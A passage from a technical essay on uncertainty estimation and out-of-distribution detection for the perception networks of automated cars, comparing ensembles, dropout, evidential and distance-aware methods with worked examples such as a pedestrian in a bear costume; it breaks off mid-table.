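The reason Gansch and Adee give for their doubt also has a gap. They are right that developers cannot build in knowledge they do not have, but the developers' ignorance of a scenario does not by itself prevent the vehicle from reacting to it. A monitor that measures how far an image lies from the training images does not require developers to have anticipated bear costumes, and radar waves reflect from a person whatever the person is wearing. Their doubt is better founded for the person printed on a bus, since nothing about that image is far from the training data.

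### What the two usages predict for a monitor

Machine-learning papers that distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty usually classify novelty as epistemic, on the grounds that the network lacks data about whatever is new. Bickford Smith and colleagues quote Kendall and Gal's much-repeated 2017 statement that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. If this were generally true, premise 2 would follow. Developers would only have to estimate epistemic uncertainty and set a threshold on it.

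On this view, epistemic uncertainty should be high for the bear costume and the tunnel glare, and low for the pedestrian at dusk and the printed person. Gansch and Adee's account implies the same for three of the four cases. Tunnel glare, for example, is a thinly covered part of something that the model does cover. The two views differ about the bear costume. If the network does not cover such an object, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is not guaranteed to be high. It may process the brown fur as an animal or a bush and produce a confident output. The disagreement therefore concerns the overlap between area 3 and OOD inputs, where engineers would want an OOD monitor.

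Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who use two kinds of uncertainty, are more cautious than the quoted statement. Their definitions assume a fixed setting, including a fixed list of possible outcomes. They write that assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible, when the setting changes, for example if somebody swaps the coin between tosses or a new rule makes "invalid" a third possible result. They do not call this ontological uncertainty, but the coin with a third outcome is much like the third planet.

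Researchers also disagree about what "epistemic" means even when nothing new is involved. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one giving an event a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the plausible models, which is at its maximum here. Others define it by how many models remain plausible, which makes it almost zero. A third group measures how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify. Two monitors described as measuring epistemic uncertainty could therefore give the same image opposite scores.

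### The kinds of uncertainty in each area

Aleatoric uncertainty does not correspond to area 1, epistemic to area 2 or ontological to area 3, largely because the areas classify scenarios by what developers know and how the vehicle behaves, while a monitor's score depends on the network. The following table adds two hypothetical scenarios to the four cases. It assumes that the car has passed its tests at dusk and fails to detect the person in the bear costume.

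| Scenario | Area | Developers' main uncertainty | Network's main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at dusk | 1 | Aleatoric, some epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Pedestrian in dense fog | 2 | Aleatoric | Aleatoric |
| Glare at a tunnel exit | 2 | Epistemic | Epistemic |
| Person in a bear costume | 3 | Ontological | Epistemic or ontological, depending on the usage |
| Person printed on a bus | 3 | Between epistemic and ontological | Little of any kind |
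| Pedestrian carrying a double bass | 4 | Ontological | Little of any kind |

In area 1, the camera image at dusk is noisy and the detector's confidence may vary from frame to frame, but the scenario is not hazardous if the car slows down early enough. Some epistemic uncertainty also remains because tests are finite. Werling and colleagues give the example of a sensor that has detected pedestrians in 1000 out of 1000 encounters, and they still estimate its failure probability at 1 in 1002. A scenario reaches area 1 when the developers judge the remaining risk to be acceptable, and they can do so even with considerable aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

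Area 2 contains both fog and tunnel glare, and they need different treatment. In dense fog, a pedestrian and a signpost may produce the same grey smudge. The network still cannot tell them apart after learning all it can from the developers' thousands of foggy images. A monitor for epistemic uncertainty should therefore give these images a low score, even though they are dangerous. It should give tunnel glare a high score because the network was trained on very few examples of it.

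In area 3, the network is wrongly confident about the person printed on the bus, and no analysis of uncertainty would reveal this. For the developers, the uncertainty falls between epistemic and ontological, because they have the relevant knowledge but have not combined it.

The pedestrian with the double bass is unknown to the developers too. The network has learned from many people with suitcases, prams and umbrellas, and it detects this one with a confidence of 0.97. This confidence is well founded, so a monitor should give the image a low score. Gansch and Adee define ontological uncertainty as ignorance of a *relevant* aspect, and the double bass turns out not to be relevant to the car's behaviour. But nobody could have known this before thinking of the scenario, so developers cannot use relevance to separate area 4 from area 3 in advance.

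### Whether the distinction depends on the model

The fog example assumes that the car has only a camera. Suppose that 100 grey smudges look identical to the camera, and 60 are pedestrians and 40 are signposts. The best possible network can then report only a 60% chance of a pedestrian for each smudge. More foggy images would confirm the 60% but would not help the network distinguish pedestrians from signposts. A thermal camera might, because pedestrians are warmer than signposts. By adding one, the engineers could reduce an uncertainty that they had called irreducible, even in the same fog.

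*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on structural engineering, builds this dependence into its definitions. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller does not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote it as saying that the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". They show the same effect with two groups of points that overlap when plotted along one axis and separate when a second axis is added. They note that a network with more inputs needs more data to learn from, so the extra measurement lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty. The engineers with the new thermal camera, for example, would at first have hardly any recordings of fog from it.

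Other sources draw the distinction differently. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call aleatoric uncertainty a property of the structure that an engineer analyses and epistemic uncertainty a property of the observer. This works well for wind on a building, which varies regardless of who measures it, but less well for the grey smudge, which results from both the fog and the choice of camera. The LessWrong forum post *aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue* takes the opposite view and attributes every noise floor to the modeller's choice of how much detail to describe.

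The distinction depends on the model, but it is not arbitrary. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* argues that the classification is unambiguous once somebody has chosen a model with a certain level of simplification. The same is true of the car. Engineers can choose its sensors, but once it has only a camera, more foggy images will not help it tell people from posts, whatever the engineers believe.

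Bickford Smith and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the set of sensors is fixed. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or an estimate of that remaining uncertainty from a half-trained model. These quantities can differ widely, and the estimates can be very inaccurate when data are scarce.

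They propose to start from a decision instead. A decision-maker has beliefs about the world, a choice of actions and a loss for each possible outcome. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action under those beliefs. Suppose the loss is 20 for failing to brake for a pedestrian, 1 for ghost braking and 0 for a correct decision. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 for braking and 10 for driving on, so the car should brake and its uncertainty is 0.5. If the probability is 0.1, the expected losses are 0.9 and 2, so the car should still brake, but its uncertainty is now 0.9. By this measure the car is more uncertain at 0.1 than at 0.5, whereas a standard measure such as entropy is highest at 0.5.

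In this framework, the reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount it would be expected to fall with unlimited further data. This amount depends on the losses, the learning method and the policy by which developers collect data. The policy matters for area 3 because a network will not learn about costumes from a fleet that never records during carnival, however many kilometres the fleet drives. Whether the uncertainty about the bear costume is reducible therefore depends on where and when the developers send their cars.

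### Data, another sensor or a smaller ODD

In a review of guidance on earthquake hazards, the US National Academies questioned whether hazard studies need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty at all, given how much the result depends on the chosen models. Werling and colleagues consider the separation helpful but not crucial, because engineers can express both kinds as probabilities and combine them into one estimate of risk.

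They demonstrate this with a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1000 representative encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Demonstrating such a low probability directly would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times the number of encounters used to test the sensors.

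But epistemic uncertainty can make seemingly independent events dependent. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider this a more important reason for distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty than knowing which ones can be reduced. If the one pedestrian missed by the second sensor was also one of the two missed by the third, perhaps because of clothing that neither detects well, the car failed to brake once in 1000 encounters, about 90 times as often as calculated. A gap in the developers' knowledge can affect several sensors at once. Calling the sample "representative" also assumes that it includes every relevant kind of encounter.

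The distinction is most useful for deciding what to do next. If the uncertainty caused by tunnel glare is epistemic, developers should record more tunnel exits. If the uncertainty caused by fog is aleatoric for a camera, they should add another sensor or exclude dense fog from the ODD, since more camera recordings wouldn't help. The LessWrong post, though sceptical, accepts that trying to learn away the thermal noise in a lidar is futile. For ontological uncertainty, developers can monitor vehicles in the field and keep the ODD small, which reduces the number of surprises without the need to predict them.

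Li and colleagues also show how engineers can decide which data to collect first. In their example, a structure has an average strength of 50 and carries an average load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4, and it fails with a probability of about 0.27%. If the true average strength were 10% lower, this probability would rise to about 1.0%, whereas a 10% higher average load would raise it to only about 0.47%. The engineers should therefore measure the strength first. Developers of a perception system could similarly compare scenarios to find which poorly known failure rate affects the total risk most, but only among scenarios already included in the calculation.

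None of these remedies fits the case of the person printed on the bus well. More data with the same wrong labels will, by definition, shrink the network's epistemic uncertainty, but the car will keep braking behind buses. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether to trust the model, and that somebody has to compare its predictions with an outside source of truth.

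## Estimating epistemic uncertainty while the network runs

A trained perception network has one set of *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and gives one output for each image. Many other sets of weights would have fitted the training images about as well. If they would all give the same output for a new image, the training data largely determine the answer. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be high when their outputs would differ, because the data then don't determine the answer. Premise 2 therefore depends on the outputs differing whenever an image is unlike the training data.

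### The posterior over weights

In the Bayesian version of this idea, developers start with a *prior* *p*(*θ*), which gives every possible set of weights *θ* a probability before training. Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data *D* into a *posterior*:

*p*(*θ* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*D*)

A set of weights has a high posterior probability if it was plausible to begin with and predicts the training labels well. For a new image *x*, the probability of a label *y* is the average over all sets of weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

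*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) *p*(*θ* | *D*) d*θ*

The epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the individual outputs around this average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that with unlimited data the posterior would shrink to a point and the spread would vanish.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior of a real perception network, because *p*(*D*) requires a sum over every possible set of weights. One approximation gives each weight its own bell curve, which doubles the number of values to learn. Another draws sets of weights at random in a way that would eventually reproduce the true posterior, but Henne and colleagues consider it too slow for most deep networks. Gillis and Trappenberg note that researchers have used large amounts of computation to produce reference posteriors, and that approximations that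 need less computation often differ substantially from them.

### Dropout, ensembles and single-pass methods

*Dropout* is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal signals to zero, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, developers leave dropout on after training. The network processes the same image many times, with a different random selection of signals set to zero each time, and the variation in its outputs serves as the estimate of uncertainty. The method is easy to add to an existing network, but Henne and colleagues saw very little variation in the outputs of VGG-16, a large image classifier. They suspected that the network had learned so many redundant paths that removing some made no difference.

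A *deep ensemble* consists of several complete networks whose predictions are averaged. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes members that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights and the order in which they receive the images.

Single-pass methods avoid the repetition. In *evidential deep learning*, the network outputs a number *α* of at least 1 for each class, and the amount above 1 is the evidence for that class. The epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the sum of the *α* values. If the classes are "pedestrian" and "animal", evidence of 18 for a pedestrian and none for an animal gives *α* values of 19 and 1, so the probability of a pedestrian is 0.95 and the uncertainty is 2/20, or 0.1. Evidence of 9 for each class gives a probability of 0.5 and the same uncertainty of 0.1.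 With no evidence for either class, the probability is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1. The method can fail because training on familiar images does not ensure that the network produces little evidence for an unfamiliar one.

*Distance-aware* methods use the network's *features*, the numbers in one of its last internal layers. *Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class after training, and gives a high uncertainty score to an image whose features fit none of these distributions. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. Both methods constrain the network so that dissimilar images do not get similar features, and both produce something close to an OOD score.

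The methods differ greatly in how much computing and storage they need. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists these requirements for the repeated methods, and the following table gives them as multiples of what a single network needs.

| Method | Computing per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, *k* passes | *k* | 1 |
| Dropout in the last layer only, *k* passes | Slightly over 1 | 1 |
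| Ensemble of *k* networks | *k* | *k* |
| Evidential or distance-aware | About 1 | About 1 |

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, has 100 milliseconds to process each image because it must handle ten a second. If one pass took 20 milliseconds, an ensemble of five would use all of that time. A hundred dropout passes would take two seconds, in which a car at 70 km/h travels 39 metres. Extra processors could run the passes in parallel, but computing power in cars is limited, which is why *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) proposes a detector that adds no computation to a pass. Developers can also train a single network to imitate an ensemble. According to Henne and colleagues, the simple way of doing this preserves the average prediction but loses how much the members' predictions differ, so the network must learn to reproduce their full spread.

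### Splitting the entropy

The spread of outputs still has to become a single number. The usual measure is *entropy*, which for a prediction *p* over several classes is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. For *M* ensemble members or dropout passes with predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M and average *p̄*, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

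*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + *I*

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, since it remains even if the members all agree. The rest, *I*, is the epistemic part. It is called the *mutual information* and measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average.

Suppose an ensemble of four has to decide between "animal" and "pedestrian" in three images.

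| Image | Members' probabilities for "animal" | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudge in dense fog | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Figure in glare at a tunnel exit | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Person in a bear costume | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both the smudge and the figure in the glare, so their total uncertainty is the same. Splitting that uncertainty into its parts distinguishes the two cases, because every member's prediction is near 0.5 for the smudge, while the members' predictions for the figure differ widely.

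No member was trained on anything like the bear costume, but all four give "animal" a probability of 0.99. The epistemic part is 0 because the predictions are identical, and the total is low because each member is confident. A monitor that used either number would rank the costume as no more suspicious than the smudge, and one that used the total would rank it as the safest of the three images. An unknown scenario goes unnoticed whenever the members all make the same confident mistake. If just one of the four gave "animal" a probability of 0.01 instead, the epistemic part would rise to 0.74 bits, which would be enough to reveal the scenario.

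A pedestrian detector calculates uncertainty only for the boxes it draws. Developers have to match boxes from different passes by position before comparing them. If no ensemble member draws a box around the person in the costume, they have no prediction whose entropy they can calculate.

### Calibration under shift and early tests on novel images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published a large comparison of how these estimates behave when images change. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny images in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand classes). They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. To measure calibration, they grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. A group with an average confidence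 of 0.9 and 75% correct predictions has a gap of 0.15. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size.

The table shows this error for the median distortion and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded. *Temperature scaling* divides a single network's raw scores by a number fitted on undistorted images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
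|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles were the most reliable under strong distortion, and five members provided most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage did not simply come from size. Using dropout only in the last layer takes less computation, but it gave lower uncertainty on changed images than full dropout did. Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased.

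These results support premise 2 only indirectly, because a blurred image of a dog still belongs to a class the network can predict. The results were worse with entirely new content. Most methods trained on handwritten digits gave confident predictions for images of letters. In a test on DNA sequences, Ovadia and colleagues mixed ten known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

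In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) directly tested uncertainty methods on new content. They trained three kinds of network on each of three image collections, one of them German traffic signs, and then added images from another source, such as Belgian traffic signs. They discarded the predictions with the lowest confidence and recorded how many errors and how many correct predictions remained. Ensembles did best, closely followed by evidential learning. The methods could detect some of the new images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but a significant share remained that none of them could discard without greatly reducing overall performance. They concluded that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough for reliable OOD detection.

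### How well the two parts separate

Even when a novel image gets a high epistemic estimate, the monitor is of limited use if ordinary ambiguous images get one too. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the entropy formula separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet, including ensembles, dropout and evidential learning, and calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates. The correlation is 1 if both estimates rank the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method.

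Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Part of the rest may come from the way networks turn raw scores into probabilities. With two classes, a score *s* becomes the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If random differences between members shift the score by 0.5 either way, a probability of 0.5 varies between 0.38 and 0.62, while one of 0.99 varies only between 0.984 and 0.994. Members therefore disagree much more about ambiguous images than about ones they classify confidently, even when their scores differ by the same amount.

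In practice, then, the smudge in the fog would probably get a high epistemic estimate too, unlike in the worked example. This does no harm if the car only slows down, since the fog is dangerous anyway. But it makes the estimate a poor sign of novelty, and engineers who used it to choose recordings for the next round of training would select many recordings of fog.

Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with two unrelated methods, one for each kind of uncertainty. A single network's entropy and a distance-based score had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The distance-based score was the best at detecting mildly distorted images, but they had trained it on distortions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the distortion was one level stronger.

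### Newer results on unfamiliar classes

The most recent large comparison is by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation. They tested more than 20 methods on images from classes absent from the training data. For ImageNet, the "near" sets contain classes that resemble the known ones, and the "far" sets contain textures and wildlife photographs. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images.

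| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
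| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

All these values are well above 0.5, so unfamiliar images tend to get higher scores, but that tendency is not enough to establish premise 2. With an AUROC of 0.783, a randomly picked image of an unfamiliar class scores lower than a randomly picked familiar one about 22% of the time. A hundred dropout passes did no better than a single network. Ten networks improved on one by less than 0.01 on the near set, which is the better comparison for a person in a costume.

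The credal score uses the same ten networks with a different formula. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any network assigns to each class and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. This needs no further training and improved all four results, so some of the weakness comes from using mutual information rather than from the ensemble.

The table also shows that results on small images can be misleading. DDU matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 but falls well below a single network on the near ImageNet set. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and similar methods among the best for OOD detection, with a fraction of an ensemble's computation. Mucsányi and colleagues, however, found DDU the worst of the 18 methods they compared on distorted ImageNet photographs. They also found that the methods ranked quite differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of thirteen tasks.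 A camera image of a street is much more like an ImageNet photograph than a CIFAR-10 thumbnail, so the less favourable ImageNet columns are probably the better guide.

### Why members make the same mistake

An ensemble reveals a gap in the training data only if its members fill it differently. If every brown, furry object in the data is labeled "animal", each member can reduce its errors by treating brown fur as a sign of an animal. This rule works on every training image, whichever random seed sets the member's starting weights.

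The members' shared design has a similar effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes gaps in the data from gaps caused by a model's structure or training. Its example is a network that fails to learn a certain traffic sign because its developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Ten networks trained with those settings could all fail on that sign.

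Hofman and colleagues tested an ensemble that needs less computation because its ten final layers share the features of one network. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. All members of the full ensemble on ImageNet started from the same pretrained weights, so they were not entirely independent. Ten networks trained from scratch might disagree more, but would take much longer to train.

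Members can also agree because of how networks extrapolate. Most networks use ReLU, a function that passes positive signals on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This makes the network a set of linear pieces. Far enough from the training data in any direction, a single piece applies, so the raw score can keep growing with distance. Suppose one member's score for "animal" grows by 1 per unit of distance and another's by 0.5. At a distance of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.62. At a distance of 10, both are above 0.99, so the members agree more closely and are more confident even though the input is further from the training data. They would disagree more if their scores grew in opposite directions, but their shared training data make it likely that the scores grow in the same direction. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) gives a theoretical explanation along these lines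 for why a large family of uncertainty estimates fails to detect OOD inputs reliably.

Gaussian processes extrapolate differently. Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that they always give high uncertainty on OOD data, whereas Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout failed to do so even in a two-dimensional toy example. This guarantee is hard to extend to images. SNGP applies a Gaussian process to a network's features, and if the network gives the bear costume the features of an animal, the costume will be close to the training data in feature space. That may be why SNGP scored below a single network in all four of Hofman and colleagues' tests. Training ensemble members to differ has not solved the problem either. One method in the same comparison rewards large weights to make the members' predictions diverge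 outside the training data, but it did worse on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ensemble.

### Ranking errors

One defence of these methods is that a car needs to detect when the network's output is likely to be wrong, not whether an image is novel. Uncertainty estimates are better at predicting errors than at detecting novelty. Mucsányi and colleagues increasingly distorted ImageNet photographs until the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%. The estimates' AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10 it fell along with the accuracy, and they suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of images may explain the difference. Driving data are plentiful but consist mostly of ordinary traffic, so it is unclear which result would apply to them.

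The reply is only weak evidence for using ensembles in particular. Hofman and colleagues rejected the images each method rated most uncertain, then averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. On ImageNet, this average was 0.935 for an ensemble of ten networks, 0.927 for a single network and 0.921 for Monte Carlo dropout. An ordinary confidence score from a single network therefore provides most of the benefit with a tenth of the computation.

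Both experiments also used only images from the known classes. An uncertain output is a useful warning when rain or poor light blurs a pedestrian, because the network's probabilities then tend to move away from 0 and 1. But engineers have already listed most of these conditions. If four networks all classify a person in a bear costume as an animal with a probability of 0.99, the uncertainty estimate will place this error among their most reliable predictions.

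## Distribution shift, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detectors

An ensemble misses the person in the bear costume when all its members make the same confident mistake. Developers can instead use an *OOD detector*, which scores how much an input differs from the training data, usually with a single network. This score could satisfy premise 2 where ensembles fail, but only if it changes when something new appears on the road.

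### Three kinds of shift

The probability that an image *x* occurs with the correct label *y* is *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*). The first factor is how often such an image occurs, and the second is how often that label is right for it. A distribution shift can change either factor.

In a *covariate shift*, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a network trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. A failing camera that blurs its images also causes a covariate shift, as does importing a car designed for American roads to Britain.

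A *semantic shift* introduces objects that belong to none of the network's classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, any label the network gives it is wrong.

In a *concept shift*, *p*(*x*) stays the same and *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, if a new traffic law classifies electric scooter riders as vehicles instead of pedestrians, the old labels for those riders become wrong. A detector that examines only images cannot detect this shift, because the images have not changed.

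By these definitions the bear costume is a covariate shift, because the correct label for its wearer is still "pedestrian", which the network can output. Ferreira and colleagues instead call it a semantic shift, a term they reserve for known classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes for a detector trained in summer. They call new classes "novelty". Many tests of OOD detectors use new classes, so their results measure something slightly different from the ability to detect a pedestrian in a bear costume.

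Tunnel glare is also a covariate shift, though a less obvious one. Suppose glare appears in one in 100,000 training images but one in 1,000 images on a commuter's route. It is a hundred times as common on the route, yet each glare image may closely resemble one in the training data. Because a shift is a property of many inputs, a monitor that has to judge each image as it arrives may not detect it.

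### Outside the domain or outside the data

Hodge and colleagues draw a diagram of nested regions. The largest, *W*, is everything a system could meet in the world. *C*, the ODD, is inside *W*, and *M*, the part the trained model covers, is inside *C*. For a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside *C*. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside *C* but may be outside *M*. The model can also have gaps within *M*, where training failed even though the data were available. For a car that can drive anywhere, *C* would be as large as *W*.

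Tunnel glare and the bear costume both fall between *C* and *M*, because an ODD for city streets excludes neither tunnels nor people in costumes. Snow is outside *C* if the car's developers have excluded it. Engineers know about such conditions because they set the boundary themselves, and the car can often check for them with simple rules. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the term OOD for inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. They call everything outside the ODD an *ODD violation* and check for it by applying fixed rules, which engineers can verify, to position and other sensor data.

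An image can look ordinary and still be outside the ODD. SMIRK's ODD allows at most one pedestrian, so an image of two people walking side by side is outside it, even though each person resembles those in the training images. Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 synthetic training images of runways with the approach paths specified for an aircraft's landing system and found that only 64% fell within those paths. They removed the rest before training. An OOD detector fitted to all the images would have accepted views from positions where the system was not supposed to work.

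Neither boundary in the diagram separates known from unknown scenarios, since the glare and the costume are in the same part of it.

### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

An ordinary classifier always returns one of its classes. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier must either return a known class or reject the input as unknown. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha et al., 2013) was the first paper to define this problem formally. Its example is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a plane. The classifier labels any input on the dogs' side of the plane as a dog, including a raccoon, however far that input lies from the dogs in the training data.

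They call the region far from all known data *open space*. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier recognises a dog and 0 elsewhere. The *open-space risk* is then

*R*_O(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

where *O* is the open space labelled "dog" and *S* is a large ball that contains both *O* and the training images of dogs. If the classifier accepts a region of volume 10 as "dog" and a volume of 8 is far from any known dog, the risk is 0.8. A classifier could reduce this risk by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted error on the training data.

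They also measure how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness is 0% when a system is trained and tested on only the ten classes it has to recognise. If 50 classes can appear in testing, it rises to 42%. Nobody can count the classes of object that might appear on a public road, and Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained setting.

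Bendale (2016) extended open-set recognition to deep networks with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability of an unknown class from the network's activations, and proved that it bounds open-space risk. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult still judged the available methods insufficient for deep networks, because a network's output for an unknown object may not show uncertainty. Limiting how far a class extends does little to help reject an unknown object whose activations are close to those of the class's known examples.

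*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats five research fields with similar aims, including open-set recognition, anomaly detection and OOD detection itself, as special cases of one problem. *Anomaly detection* looks for inputs that differ greatly from the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an anomaly may be a rare input from the training distribution, so finding one does not prove that the distribution has shifted.

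| Task | What it should flag | Glare at a tunnel exit | Person in a bear costume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Inputs very different from most others | Yes | Yes |
| Open-set recognition | Objects of unknown classes | No | No, because "pedestrian" is a known class |
| OOD detection, broadly defined | Inputs from another distribution | Unclear, because the data contain a few such images | Yes |

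An ideal open-set classifier would label the costumed person "pedestrian" without raising a flag. A flag is second best, useful when the network gets the label wrong.

The meanings of "known" and "unknown" also differ between fields. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "known unknown classes" for training examples labelled as belonging to no class of interest, such as background images. For a pedestrian detector, these could include animals it has been trained to ignore. Madala and Do, however, call an input a known unknown when a monitor detects that the model is uncertain about it.

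### How a detector computes its score

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score *z*ₖ for each class *k*, which researchers call a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

The oldest and simplest detector, *maximum softmax probability*, flags an image when the network's highest class probability is low. It assumes the network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues caution that softmax only rescales the raw scores to add up to 1, and often gives overconfident predictions.

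The *energy* score uses the raw scores directly:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ)

It is high when all the raw scores are low, and so relies on unfamiliar inputs activating every class weakly.

The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the features *h*(*x*) from the layer before. Developers calculate the mean *μ*_c of the features for each class *c* in the training data, and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features spread around these means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

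*M*(*x*) = min_c (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

*Σ*⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features.

Suppose a network has two classes, "pedestrian" and "animal". To keep the arithmetic short, its two features are also its raw scores. The mean is (6, 1) for pedestrians and (1, 6) for animals. The features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so *M* is the ordinary squared distance. The table gives one minus the maximum softmax probability, so that a higher value means a more suspicious input in every column.

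| Image | Raw scores (pedestrian, animal) | 1 − max. softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
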